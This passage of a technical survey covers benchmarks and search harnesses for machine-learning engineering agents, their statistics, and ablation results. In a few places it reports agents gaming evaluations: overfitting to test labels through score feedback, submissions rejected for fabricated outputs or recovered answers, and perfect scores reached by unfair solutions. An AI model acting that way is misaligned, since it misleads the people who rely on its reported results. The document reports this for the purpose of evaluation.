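Bootstrapping can understate uncertainty when there are few runs. If an agent fails all three attempts at a task, every resample also contains three failures, so the method estimates no uncertainty for that task. Yet an agent with a 20% chance of success would fail three times in a row about half the time. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarks in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrapped 95% intervals often miss the true value when there are few seeds, and recommended at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. Researchers are unlikely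 to run a 24-hour benchmark that many times, so published intervals for these agents are probably somewhat too narrow.

Comparing two agents task by task and averaging the differences is better than comparing their overall averages. Suppose one agent reaches the 20th percentile on a hard task and the 90th on an easy one, while another reaches the 25th and the 95th. The tasks differ by 70 points, but the second agent is ahead by five on both. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), a study of coding agents' tools, found that several of its main comparisons became statistically significant once results were paired by task.

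Brilliantov and colleagues also pair by task. In one comparison, they test a coding agent that works in one long session against a harness that runs a series of shorter sessions and uses a formula, UCB1, to choose which earlier solution to improve. The single session's medal rate was 6.6 points higher (95% interval 0.4 to 12.9), and its percentile rank was 2.4 points higher (−1.1 to 5.9). Only the medal-rate interval excludes zero, so the evidence that the single session is better depends on the metric.

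That comparison is one of ten in the same table, each made on two metrics. Even if none of the designs differed, we would still expect one of the 20 intervals to exclude zero by chance. An interval that starts at 0.4 is therefore weak evidence by itself, although the single session also won significantly more medals than the three other designs in the table.

Detecting small improvements takes many more runs than agent developers usually make. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran six set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They calculated that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. MLE-bench has only 75 tasks, so each task has a larger effect on the average. If results on each task were as noisy as on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a two-point gain would take about 60 runs,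 or 108,000 processor-hours, for each agent.

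## How do other benchmarks of this kind differ?

MLE-bench gives the agent no starting code, shows it no test score while it works, and compares its result with a Kaggle leaderboard. Other benchmarks differ on each of these points, so similar scores on two benchmarks can reflect very different abilities.

### Starting code

In MLAgentBench, one of the earliest benchmarks of this kind, most tasks require the agent to improve a program that already works. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 15 tasks, and the final version has 13.

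Each task consists of a written goal and a folder of files. One task provides a program that trains a simple neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the agent has to make the network more accurate. The agent can read, write, copy and edit files, undo an edit, run any Python script and declare its final answer. Each action returns text, such as a file's contents or a script's output. The agent cannot see the program that computes the final score. A few tasks, including two of Kaggle's introductory competitions, come with no baseline model, so the agent has to write its own model.

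According to the *MLAgentBench* code repository, a run succeeds if its final result is more than 10% better than the starting program's average. How hard this is depends on the starting program. If the 10% is relative, an accuracy of 0.50 has to rise above 0.55, but a program that starts above 0.91 can't improve by 10%. The criterion also doesn't compare the agent's result with a human's.

Starting code makes it easier for the agent to produce a file the grader can score. On MLE-bench, one in six of o1-preview's attempts failed to do this. Even so, the best agent in the final *MLAgentBench* paper (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), which used Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in only 37.5% of runs on average. Success rates ranged from 100% on well-known older datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle competitions, some of which may have appeared after the agents' underlying models were trained. The tasks differ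 in both familiarity and difficulty, so either could explain the gap.

Zou and colleagues object that most MLAgentBench tasks consist of a single script, unlike real projects. They built the eight tasks of FML-bench on existing research codebases instead.

Like MLE-bench, DSBench has agents start from scratch, but its developers automated the preparation of competitions, which Chan and colleagues did by hand. *DSBench* (2024) explains that they kept only competitions with a training file, a test file and a sample submission, so that one program could split every training set 80:20. That left 74 of the 648 competitions they had found. Chan and colleagues point out that this filter removes many interesting competitions with unusual formats. DSBench also has 466 questions on analysing financial data, which don't involve training a model.

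DSBench scores an agent by how much of the distance it covers between a baseline result $b$ and the best known result $g$. For an agent with result $p$, the score on one task is

$$\max\left(\frac{p-b}{g-b},\ 0\right).$$

DSBench divides an agent's improvement over a baseline by the gap between the baseline and the best result. If the baseline is 0.80, the best result 0.90 and the agent's result 0.85, the score is 0.5. FML-bench's formula would give 0.05, because it divides the same improvement by the full range of the metric. GPT-4 averaged 45.5% on DSBench with a harness called AutoGen. Programs written by human contestants averaged 65.0%, but only on the 22 competitions for which the benchmark's developers found code that still ran, so the comparison is rough.

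### Feedback from the test labels

MLE-Dojo combines 68 competitions from MLE-bench, 74 from DSBench and 75 others. After removing duplicates, Qiang and colleagues had more than 200, of which they reserve 150 for training agents and use 50 for testing them. The agent works through five actions:

| Action | What it returns |
|---|---|
| request_info | The task description, a sample submission, the structure of the data and the locations of the data and output folders |
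| validate_code | Printed output and any syntax or runtime errors, but no score |
| execute_code | Errors from the program or the submission file; if both are valid, the raw test score and the HumanRank score |
| get_history | The agent's earlier actions and their results |
| reset | A fresh start of the whole environment |

Only the execute_code action counts as a submission. It scores the predictions against the test labels, so an agent can compare two solutions without setting aside validation data, but the agent can also overfit to those labels by keeping whatever happens to score well. Qiang and colleagues set no limit on submissions, but a run ends after 15 actions or 12 hours, which leaves little room for such trial and error.

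Their main experiment compared eight models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows each model's average HumanRank score as a percentage. "Lite" stands for MLE-bench Lite.

| Model | Lite | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0 | 42.6 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.4 | 38.1 | 28.5 | 34.3 |
| o3-mini | 56.5 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 48.6 | 37.5 | 30.9 | 23.1 |
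| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.3 | 37.9 | 28.4 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.5 | 30.4 | 28.4 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.9 | 19.0 | 30.0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 10.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in every column. Qiang and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, which come from chess and score each model by its wins and losses against the others. o3-mini had a higher Elo rating on images than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,207 to 1,177. Averages and Elo ratings can rank models differently because winning margins affect only the averages.

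The models differed widely in how often they asked for scores. When running code, o3-mini chose execute_code more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it only about 20% of the time and otherwise used validate_code. At that rate, GPT-4o would get about three scores in a 15-action run. But asking for scores more often was not enough to do well. Gemini 2.0 Flash submitted code for scoring about as readily as the stronger models, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro's code failed less often, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash finished in the lower half of the table on most kinds of task.

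Results on MLE-Dojo can't be compared directly with scores on MLE-bench, even for the same competition. A large part of MLE-bench's difficulty is that agents must judge their own work without the test labels, and MLE-Dojo removes that difficulty.

### Medical imaging

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) keeps the general format of MLE-bench and its 24-hour limit but uses only medical images. Its 20 tasks come from ten competitions on Grand Challenge, a website for medical imaging contests, and include outlining stroke damage in MRI scans, finding abnormal teeth in X-rays and rating the quality of CT images. For most tasks, the agent must submit a folder of prediction files, such as three-dimensional masks that mark a tumour, rather than just a table. It gets a script that computes the official metrics, but no test labels.

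Kenia and colleagues tested three harnesses, all running OpenAI's GPT-5, on an 80 GB H100 GPU. AIDE and ML-Master both search through a tree of possible solutions, while R&D-Agent has one module that proposes ideas and another that writes and repairs the code. The average percentile ranks were 9.1 for AIDE, 4.5 for ML-Master and 12.2 for R&D-Agent. Of the 60 runs, 32 ranked at the 0th percentile and three more failed to produce a result.

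The percentiles make the agents look worse than they would on MLE-bench's scale, because Kenia and colleagues compare them with at most the ten best human entries in each competition. An agent that ranked just below those ten on every metric would be at the 0th percentile, even if it beat hundreds of other contestants.

The raw scores show that most of these runs fell far short. Many of the tasks use the Dice score, which measures how well a predicted region overlaps the true one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. On stroke damage, the three agents scored 0.04, 0.00 and 0.02, while the human reference was 0.79. One of the few good results was R&D-Agent's 2.66 on CT image quality, where the human reference was 2.74. This was the only task that required no files beyond a table.

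Kenia and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents' missing medical knowledge and weak engineering. Many of the scans are three-dimensional, with spacing between points that varies between scans, and some pathology slides have billions of pixels and must be processed in patches. The agents often overlooked nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining structures in medical scans. They also typically used only 10–20% of the graphics processor's memory and ran one experiment at a time.

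To look for causes more systematically, Kenia and colleagues used GPT-5 to check the logs for 13 strategies that earlier research had found among winners of biomedical competitions. The agents almost never combined several models, brought in outside data or tuned how they varied the training images. R&D-Agent used the winning strategies much more often than the other two, but its results were only slightly better.

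Kenia and colleagues gave three agents the winners' reports on their methods, but not their code, for ten medical competitions from MLE-bench. The reports should have helped if the agents mainly lacked ideas. Scores rose in nine of the 30 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in five, counting a failed run as the worst result. AIDE improved from 0.81 to 0.91 on one chest X-ray task but dropped from 0.37 to zero on outlining organs in MRI scans. Kenia and colleagues conclude that the agents could not do the engineering the methods required. This is plausible, although the reports may also have led agents to attempt more than they could finish in a day, and some of the changes are probably due to chance.

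The choice of backbone seems to matter more than Kenia and colleagues suggest. They call its effect secondary because no backbone made the agents competitive with the human experts. But on stroke damage, replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised AIDE's Dice score from 0.04 to 0.45 and ML-Master's from 0.00 to 0.65. Those higher scores reached only the 5th and 25th percentiles, so most of the improvement is not visible in a comparison with the top ten. On CT image quality, however, Claude did worse than GPT-5 with both harnesses.

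### Published research

Some benchmarks replace the leaderboard with the results of published research. *NatureBench* (2026) has 90 tasks from papers in Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025, on subjects such as protein biology, molecular design and physical modelling. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper or its method, and it can't search the web. It has four hours and, on all but three tasks, one graphics processor.

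During those four hours, the agent can send predictions to a scoring service any number of times, and the clock stops while the service computes the scores. Each query returns the raw test scores, the distance from the published result and the agent's best score so far. As in MLE-Dojo, an agent can therefore tune its solution to the test labels. After the run, a language model checks for fabricated outputs, recovered answers and misuse of the feedback. It rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's 89 scored submissions and none of Claude Opus 4.7's.

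The score for each test is the relative gap

$$g = d\,\frac{m-m_{\text{pub}}}{|m_{\text{pub}}|},$$

where $m$ is the agent's result, $m_{\text{pub}}$ is the published one, and $d$ is 1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are better. An agent matches the published result if its average gap on a task is at least 0, and surpasses it if the gap is above 0.1.

The threshold for surpassing a result is much harder to reach on some metrics than on others. If the published accuracy is 0.85, the agent needs more than 0.935. If it is 0.92, even a perfect score misses the threshold, because the gap is less than 0.1. When the metric measures error, the gap has no lower limit, so an error ten times the published one gives a gap of −9. A few such failures can pull the mean far below the median. Claude Opus 4.7's median gap was −0.007, but its mean was −4.54.

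Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested. It matched the published result on 47.8% of the tasks (43 of 90) and surpassed it on 17.8% (16). GPT-5.5 matched 44.4% and surpassed 14.4%. *NatureBench* also examined how ten of the models worked. They most often succeeded by turning the scientific problem into a familiar prediction task, which accounted for 45.5% of the valid successes. The paper attributed 45.1% of failures to a poor choice of method and 24.4% to too little computation.

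Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much the choice of method mattered. To check that the tasks were solvable, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to reproduce the methods. It came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, it had matched or beaten the published result on 33. As with the winners' reports in ReX-MLE, knowing a working method did not give the agent an obvious advantage. The developers blame the remaining failures on the agents' abilities and the limited time and hardware.

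Two smaller benchmarks also go beyond ordinary Kaggle problems. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven competitions on open research problems, and the best agent tested closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human contestant. AIRS-Bench, described in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), has 20 tasks from machine learning papers and allows 24 hours on an H200 processor. Hambardzumyan and colleagues beat the published result on several of these tasks with AIRA2, but warn that perfect scores usually came from unfair solutions.

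### The main benchmarks compared

In the table, "own runs" means that the agent sees the output of its own code, including any validation scores it computes.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting code | Feedback visible during the run | Human comparison | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | 13 | For most tasks | Own runs | None | Varies; 30 or 50 actions in the 2023 experiments |
| DSBench (modelling tasks) | 74 | No | Own runs | Contestants' programs for 22 competitions | Fixed number of steps |
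| MLE-bench | 75 | No | Own runs and a format check | Kaggle leaderboard | 24 hours |
| MLE-Dojo | Over 200, with 50 for testing | No | Own runs, test score and leaderboard position | Kaggle leaderboard | 12 hours and 15 actions |
| ReX-MLE | 20 | No | Own runs, with a script for the official metrics | At most the ten best entries | 24 hours |
| NatureBench | 90 | No | Own runs, test scores and gap to the published result | Published result | 4 hours |

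## How do agents turn execution results into better solutions?

After each run, an agent has to decide which of its programs to work on next and what to change in it. Most harnesses built for these benchmarks use fixed rules to choose the program and the backbone model to choose the change, while in a coding agent the backbone model chooses both.

### AIDE's tree of programs

AIDE did best in the original MLE-bench experiments, and many later harnesses build on its design. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AIDE* as a search through a tree in which every node is a complete Python program. Each program loads the data, trains a model, prints a validation score and writes a file of predictions. Each branch connects a program to a revision of it.

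At every step, AIDE applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If it has fewer initial programs than planned, it drafts another. The backbone writes a short plan and then a program that carries it out.
2. If a program has crashed and its branch has not used up its allowed repairs, AIDE debugs it. The backbone gets the program and the error trace, and tries to fix the bug without changing the approach.
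3. Otherwise, AIDE improves the working program with the best validation score. The backbone makes exactly one change, such as adding a feature, so that any difference in the score can be traced to it.

When the time or the number of steps runs out, AIDE submits the predictions of the program with the best validation score.

Here is a small example on the Titanic task with three initial drafts. The scores are invented.

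| Node | Revises | Step | Program | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Draft | Logistic regression | 0.79 |
| 2 | – | Draft | Gradient-boosted trees | Crash |
| 3 | – | Draft | Small neural network | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2 | Debug | Trees, with sex recoded as a number | 0.82 |
| 5 | 4 | Improve | Adds family size | 0.84 |
| 6 | 5 | Improve | Uses deeper trees | 0.83 |

After the third draft, AIDE repairs node 2 because that program crashed. The repaired program, node 4, has the best score so far, so AIDE improves it and gets node 5. AIDE then tries deeper trees in node 5's program, which make the score slightly worse. Node 5 still has the best score, so the next step would start from it again, and AIDE would submit it if the run ended here. If node 4 had also crashed, AIDE would have tried to repair it, and would have abandoned the branch once it reached the limit on repairs.

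The backbone model's prompt contains the program to revise, a few facts about the data, and a summary of earlier attempts and their scores. Leaving out the full record of the run keeps the prompt short however long the run lasts. According to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), a second language model reads the plan, the code and the program's printed output, then writes a report on the attempt.

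In an early test on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data, AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51% of human contestants on average. A human engineer directing ChatGPT beat 41%. H2O AutoML, a conventional tool that searches a preset range of models, beat 35%, but Jiang and colleagues gave it only ten minutes per competition.

AIDE's rule for choosing a program can make it abandon a promising one too early. In the example, AIDE will never return to the neural network, because another program already scores higher, even though one or two changes might have taken the network past 0.84.

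### Operators and search policies

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a less narrow search would do better. They describe an agent as a set of operators plus a search policy. An operator turns one or more programs into a new one, as AIDE's draft, debug and improve steps do. The search policy picks which program to work on. Their software, AIRA-dojo, lets researchers change either part while keeping the other fixed.

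All their agents judge a program by five-fold cross-validation. The program splits the labelled data into five parts, trains on four and validates on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been used for validation, and averages the five scores.

They compared three search policies. Greedy search is AIDE's policy of always improving the program with the best score.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also spends time on programs that look worse but that the agent has explored less. It starts at the root of the tree and moves down, at each level choosing the child $v$ of the current node $u$ with the highest value of

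$$Q(v)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

$Q(v)$ is the average score of the programs tried in that child's branch, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $N$ counts the visits to a node. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to $N(v)$ to avoid division by zero.) The second term is larger for branches with fewer visits, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. If $c$ is 0.25 and the parent has had 20 visits, a child with an average of 0.80 after ten visits gets a value of 0.94, while one with an average of 0.70 after two visits gets 1.01. The search therefore goes to the second child, although its average is lower. When the search reaches the end of a branch, the agent writes several revisions of that program, runs them and updates the averages on the way back to the root.

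Evolutionary search keeps a fixed-size population of programs. It picks parents at random, favoring better ones, and either improves one parent or combines two with an operator called crossover. The new programs replace the worst in the population. In the Titanic example, crossover might average the predictions of the trees and the neural network.

With AIDE's own operators, neither MCTS nor evolutionary search did noticeably better than greedy search. Changing $c$ made little difference either. Toledo and colleagues concluded that the operators were holding the agents back, and they wrote new ones that differ from AIDE's in three ways:

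- The prompts ask for simple ideas at first and more ambitious ones later.
- When the backbone improves a program, it sees only earlier revisions of that same program and has to propose something different. When it debugs, it sees all the earlier repairs in that chain, so that it doesn't keep undoing and redoing the same fix.
- The prompts encourage models that reason before answering to do so at length, and the amount of text they generated roughly doubled.

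The best combination, MCTS with the new operators, raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. Most of the rise came from the operators. With DeepSeek-R1 and 20 runs per task, greedy search won medals in 39.8% of attempts with the old operators and 45.5% with the new ones. Switching from greedy search to MCTS added only about two more points. With OpenAI's o3, greedy search and MCTS won about the same number of medals, though MCTS won slightly more golds.

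The operators changed in three ways at once, so these results don't show which change mattered. Some of the gain may come from the longer reasoning.

The set-up around the agent had an even larger effect. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in about 35% of attempts at the Lite tasks in the original experiments, and in 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran it in AIRA-dojo. They attribute the improvement to their software, but they also used an H200 processor, which has almost six times the memory of the A10 used originally.

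### Diagnosis as a direction for the next change

A search policy reduces each run to a score and ranks programs by that score. *Reasoning as Gradient* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this discards most of the information from a run. For example, if a training log shows overfitting, the agent could try a smaller model.

The title refers to the way neural networks learn. A gradient is a calculation that shows whether to raise or lower each number in the network to reduce the network's error, so training does not have to try adjustments at random. Zhang and colleagues want the backbone's diagnosis to guide revisions to a program in the same way. This is only an analogy, as they acknowledge, because a diagnosis has none of a gradient's mathematical guarantees.

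Their agent, Gome, works on several chains of revisions in parallel, each starting from a different idea. Each round has four steps:

1. Gome runs the current program and collects its score, its logs and the changes from the best earlier version.
2. It checks the format of the output, looks for signs of data leakage or overfitting, and judges whether the last change had the intended effect. A higher score is not enough for Gome to accept a change.
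3. It stores accepted changes in a memory that all the chains share, with a note of what happened and how much the score moved.
4. The backbone lists the program's current problems and proposes a remedy for each. It rates the proposals, with expected impact counting for 40% of the rating, and Gome picks one of the top few at random.

Gome won medals in 35.1% of attempts on the full MLE-bench, using GPT-5 and 12 hours on one V100, an older graphics processor. ML-Master, which uses a form of MCTS, won medals in 24.0% with the same model, hardware and time.

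A closer comparison kept Gome's prompts and software but replaced its method of choosing changes with MCTS. The table gives medal rates for six of the ten backbones tested, each averaged over two or three runs.

| Backbone | Gome | Gome with MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.0% | 25.3% |
| o3 | 32.5% | 26.7% |
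| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 28.0% |

Tree search did better with the three weakest models, and diagnosis did better with the other seven. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a weak model often misdiagnoses the problem, and trying many alternatives protects against that. Most of the differences are only one or two points, too small to establish anything with so few runs. The gaps of 5.8 points for o3 and 7.1 for GPT-5 are better evidence, although the team that built the MCTS version was comparing it with a method of their own.

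Tests that removed parts of Gome also suggest that the diagnosis matters. When simple error-correction prompts replaced it, the medal rate fell from 35.1% to 25.8%, and the share of changes that Gome accepted fell from 41.1% to 22.6%. Removing the shared memory reduced the medal rate to 28.9%, and using one chain instead of several reduced it to 32.4%.

In tree search, the backbone can also diagnose problems, because AIDE's debugging prompt includes the error trace and AIRA-dojo's improvement prompt includes everything the previous program printed. Gome requires a diagnosis and uses it to choose the next change.

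### Memory within a competition

In an ordinary tree search, a discovery in one branch does little to improve the others. If a feature based on passengers' titles improved the neural network in the Titanic example, the agent would have to rediscover it in the branch with the boosted trees. AIDE's summary of earlier attempts is meant to help with this, but when Toledo and colleagues removed it, the medal rate hardly changed.

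The agent in *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has a more elaborate way of sharing discoveries. It runs a version of MCTS in which a new program has one parent but can also draw on programs elsewhere in the tree. When a branch stops improving, the backbone model reviews that branch's recent attempts. Later in the run, it can also look at the best programs from other branches. If the whole search is stuck, MLEvolve starts a new branch that combines ideas from several old ones.

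MLEvolve's search also narrows over time. It starts with a formula like the one above, then increasingly picks from a short list of the best programs overall, with probability inversely proportional to their rank. In a list of three, the programs would have chances of 55%, 27% and 18%. MLEvolve first spread its effort over the equivalent of 4.8 branches and ended with 2.8, while ordinary MCTS stayed near 4.3.

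MLEvolve also keeps a searchable memory of the run. Each record contains a plan, its outcome and an analysis. Before revising a program, the agent searches the memory with its draft plan and retrieves similar plans that succeeded or failed. After a crash, it searches with the error message and retrieves fixes for similar errors. A second part of the memory, built before the run from public code and competition websites, lists suitable models for each type of task, with advice on using them.

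With Gemini 3.1 Pro, MLEvolve won medals in 65.3% of attempts on the full MLE-bench in 12 hours, on an H200. Du and colleagues then removed one component at a time and tested each version on MLE-bench Lite:

| Version | Medal rate | Human contestants beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.8% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary MCTS instead of the new search | 68.2% | 79.9% |
| No memory | 68.2% | 81.9% |
| Whole program rewritten at every step | 72.7% | 84.1% |

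These medal rates correspond to 18, 15, 15 and 16 of the 22 competitions, which suggests one run of each version. A difference of three competitions could partly be luck, and Toledo and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per task because agents' rankings change easily with fewer. The version without memory also lost the prepared advice on models, so the drop does not measure the value of sharing lessons between branches. In further tests of the search, the most important feature was reviewing a branch's own recent attempts, which requires no links between branches.

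### Memory between competitions

Some agents, like human contestants, draw on experience from earlier competitions. ML-Master 2.0, for example, condenses lessons from one task for use in others. These lessons complicate testing because they may contain the answer. An agent that searches the web or consults a collection of Kaggle advice might find the winning solution to the competition it is attempting.

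Jin and colleagues designed their experiment to prevent this. They collected 160 Kaggle competitions, sorted them into 12 domains and set one aside in each domain as a test. An agent read the winning teams' reports and code for the other 148, none of which could have been influenced by the test competitions, for instance by being a later edition of one. It then wrote three kinds of advice:

- 148 competition insights explain the decisions behind the winning solutions to one competition.
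- 12 domain insights reconcile the lessons from all the competitions in a domain.
- 16 improvement insights describe common problems, such as a validation split that doesn't resemble the test data, and how contestants fixed them.

Most of the advice pairs a condition with an action, so an agent can skip whatever does not apply. Writing it all cost $903 in model fees.

One test competition shows how such advice can help. The task is to forecast hourly electricity use and production for Estonian customers with solar panels. When the program makes a forecast, the latest available consumption figures are two days old. Without advice, one agent wrote a program that used averages including figures from up to two hours before the forecast. Those figures existed in the training data, so the validation error was 29. They were missing at test time, so the program replaced them with zeros, and the test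 error was 234.

The domain insight, drawn from competitions on COVID-19 cases, small businesses and retail sales, was to avoid figures too recent to be available when the forecast is made. An agent with the insights used only figures at least 48 hours old. Its validation error was slightly worse, at 32, but its test error was 57. Test error averaged 228 over six runs without the insights and 65 over six runs with them.

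To combine the 12 tasks, Jin and colleagues rescaled each task's test scores so that the worst run in the main comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. They tried two ways of giving the agent the advice. A playbook puts the full text in the prompt from the start. With skills, the agent sees the domain insight and a list of short descriptions, and can open the other insights on demand.

| Advice given | Average rescaled score |
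|---|---|
| None | 0.302 |
| Everything, as skills | 0.676 |
| Everything, as a playbook | 0.673 |
| Domain insights only | 0.595 |
| Competition insights only | 0.608 |
| Improvement insights only | 0.611 |

The full set of insights more than doubled the average score, and with skills the improvement was statistically significant on 11 of the 12 tasks. However, a rescaled score of 0.676 does not measure medal performance, and rescaling magnifies small differences when all the runs on a task score close together. Any one of the three kinds of insight gave most of the benefit, so they overlap a good deal.

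Agents read a skill in full in only 19 of 72 runs, so most of the gain must have come from the domain insight and the short descriptions. This may also help explain why agents in medical competitions gained so little from the winners' reports that Kenia and colleagues gave them. Those reports described whole methods that the agents had to build, which is harder than acting on a short warning about the age of the data.

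These experiments used a cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the backbone. Jin and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. On one, which involves matching photographs of the same scene, skills raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average score from 42.8 to 52.0, above the 43.3 needed for gold on the human leaderboard. On the other, the improvement was not significant, and neither model reached the human median with or without skills.

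### Search strategies compared on equal terms

Most of the agents above differ in backbone, hardware and time as well as strategy, so their medal rates can't show which strategy is best. Zou and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on FML-bench, whose May 2026 version has 18 tasks. Six agents kept their own search strategies, prompts and memory but shared one backbone (GPT-5.4), one code editor and one system for running experiments. Each agent could run up to 100 experiments per task, and the researchers repeated everything three times.

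The table also includes AdaptiveSearch, an agent the researchers designed after seeing the first results. Improvement is the average gain over the starting program as a share of the metric's full range.

| Agent | Strategy | Improvement | Pairwise win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches | 0.208 | 58.6% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 56.2% |
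| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | Greedy, with several drafts | 0.178 | 49.4% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 52.8% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains | 0.132 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | MCTS | 0.132 | 28.4% |

Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has the simplest strategy. It makes a change, keeps it if the validation score improves and otherwise undoes it. It did as well as the four-stage tree search of the AI Scientist v2, and much better than AIRA's Monte Carlo tree search.

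A few tasks strongly influence these averages. On one privacy task, Autoresearch scored 0.575 and AIRA scored 0.011, a gap that accounts for about half of the difference between their averages. But AIRA also has by far the lowest win rate, which does not depend on the size of the score differences, so its poor result is not due to that task alone.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the best strategy depends on how often a small change helps. Greedy search makes quick progress when many small changes help, but it gets stuck when few do, and an agent that keeps exploring several branches then has a better chance of improving its solution. When they split the tasks this way, Autoresearch ranked first on those with frequent improvements and sixth on the rest.

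AdaptiveSearch puts this idea into practice. It begins like Autoresearch and, after a set number of experiments without progress, switches to developing several of its best programs side by side. Its average score is only 0.015 higher than that of the AI Scientist v2, which is too small a lead to be conclusive. The AI Scientist v2's three runs on one task differed so much that this task alone adds at least 0.01 to the standard error of its average. Zou and colleagues also tested AdaptiveSearch on the same 18 tasks that had given them the idea.

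The shared editor may have put some agents at a disadvantage, because Zou and colleagues had to remove each agent's own editor and some of its supporting parts. Even so, their results support Toledo and colleagues' finding that a more sophisticated search policy does not by itself produce better solutions. AIDE remains competitive with some newer systems. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, MLEvolver (a different system from MLEvolve) won medals in 16 of the 22 Lite competitions, compared with 14 for OpenEvolve and 13 for AIDE.

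### Coding agents

In all these harnesses except that of Jin and colleagues, a program outside the backbone controls the search by determining which solution comes next and what the prompt contains. In a coding agent, the backbone itself determines each step within one long session.

After a crash, AIRA-dojo gives the language model the broken program and the error trace. The model has to return a complete corrected program, which then runs from the beginning. AIRA-dojo's prompts for new programs also forbid code that only explores the data. A coding agent can instead inspect the column that caused the crash and test a fix before starting the full run. It can also look at the rows its trained model gets wrong before deciding what to improve. None of AIDE's three steps allows for this.

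One drawback of this freedom is that a coding agent has to keep track of its own best version and decide when to stop, whereas a search harness records every program and its score, submits the best one and continues until the time is up. Another is that the agent's session keeps growing, because every command and its output stay in the context window. Jiang and colleagues designed AIDE partly to avoid this growth.

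The two approaches can be combined. Jin and colleagues used a coding agent whose harness also stores every solution in a tree, so that the agent can return to an earlier one. Toledo and colleagues propose a search harness whose operators are coding agents.

When the backbone makes the decisions, how long it keeps working affects how much feedback it gets. On the photo-matching task, where each run could last 12 hours, DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually stopped after three and a half to just over five hours and tried an average of 2.5 to 4 solutions, depending on the advice it was given. GPT-6.1 Sol worked for about ten hours and tried 9 to 13. A search harness would have kept both models working until the deadline, but only tests that give both designs the same backbone and the same amount of time can show whether that leads to better solutions.

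## How much better do agents do when they can run their code?

Agents do much better when they can run their code, but the size of the gain depends on how much feedback they get otherwise. An agent with no feedback writes one program and never sees the result. With limited feedback, it sees an error trace after each crash. With full interaction, it can run any command in a shell and read the output. Each experiment below compares two of these conditions.

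### One round against ten

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closest to testing agents with no feedback at all. The researchers built an agent on DeepSeek-V3.2 with parts they could switch on and off, and allowed each run up to 24 hours on an A100. The baseline agent writes a program, runs it, looks at the errors and scores, and revises it, for up to ten rounds. The version without feedback stops after one round. They tested both on the 75 MLE-bench competitions and on K-LIVE, a new set of 25 competitions still open on Kaggle.

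| Rounds | MLE-bench score | K-LIVE percentile | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7% | 47.2 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 38.4% | 65.8 | 5.8 million |
| 5 | 45.6% | 74.1 | 9.2 million |
| 10 | 52.4% | 81.3 | 17.6 million |

Limiting the agent to one round hurt its performance more than any other single change. Taking away its access to documentation and similar solutions lowered its MLE-bench score by 11.2 points, while adding a planning step or a log of past experiments changed the score by less than two points.

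However, feedback may not explain the whole 34-point gap. The ten-round agent used eight times as many tokens and had ten chances to write a good program. A fairer comparison would let the other agent write ten independent programs and submit the one with the best validation score, but the study didn't test this. The feedback also included leaderboard scores, and the K-LIVE results are positions on the public leaderboard, so the agent may have tuned its solutions to the scores used to grade it.

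The MLE-bench numbers are even harder to interpret, because the paper describes them as medal rates in one place and percentile ranks in another. If they are medal rates, 52.4% is almost twice what Gome achieved with the same underlying model. The study is good evidence that a single attempt without seeing results works badly, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from seeing them.

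### A shell instead of a chat window

Brilliantov and colleagues compared limited feedback with full interaction in a better-controlled experiment. They kept the underlying language model, hardware and time limit the same and changed only how the model works with the computer. Each attempt lasted up to six hours and produced one submission.

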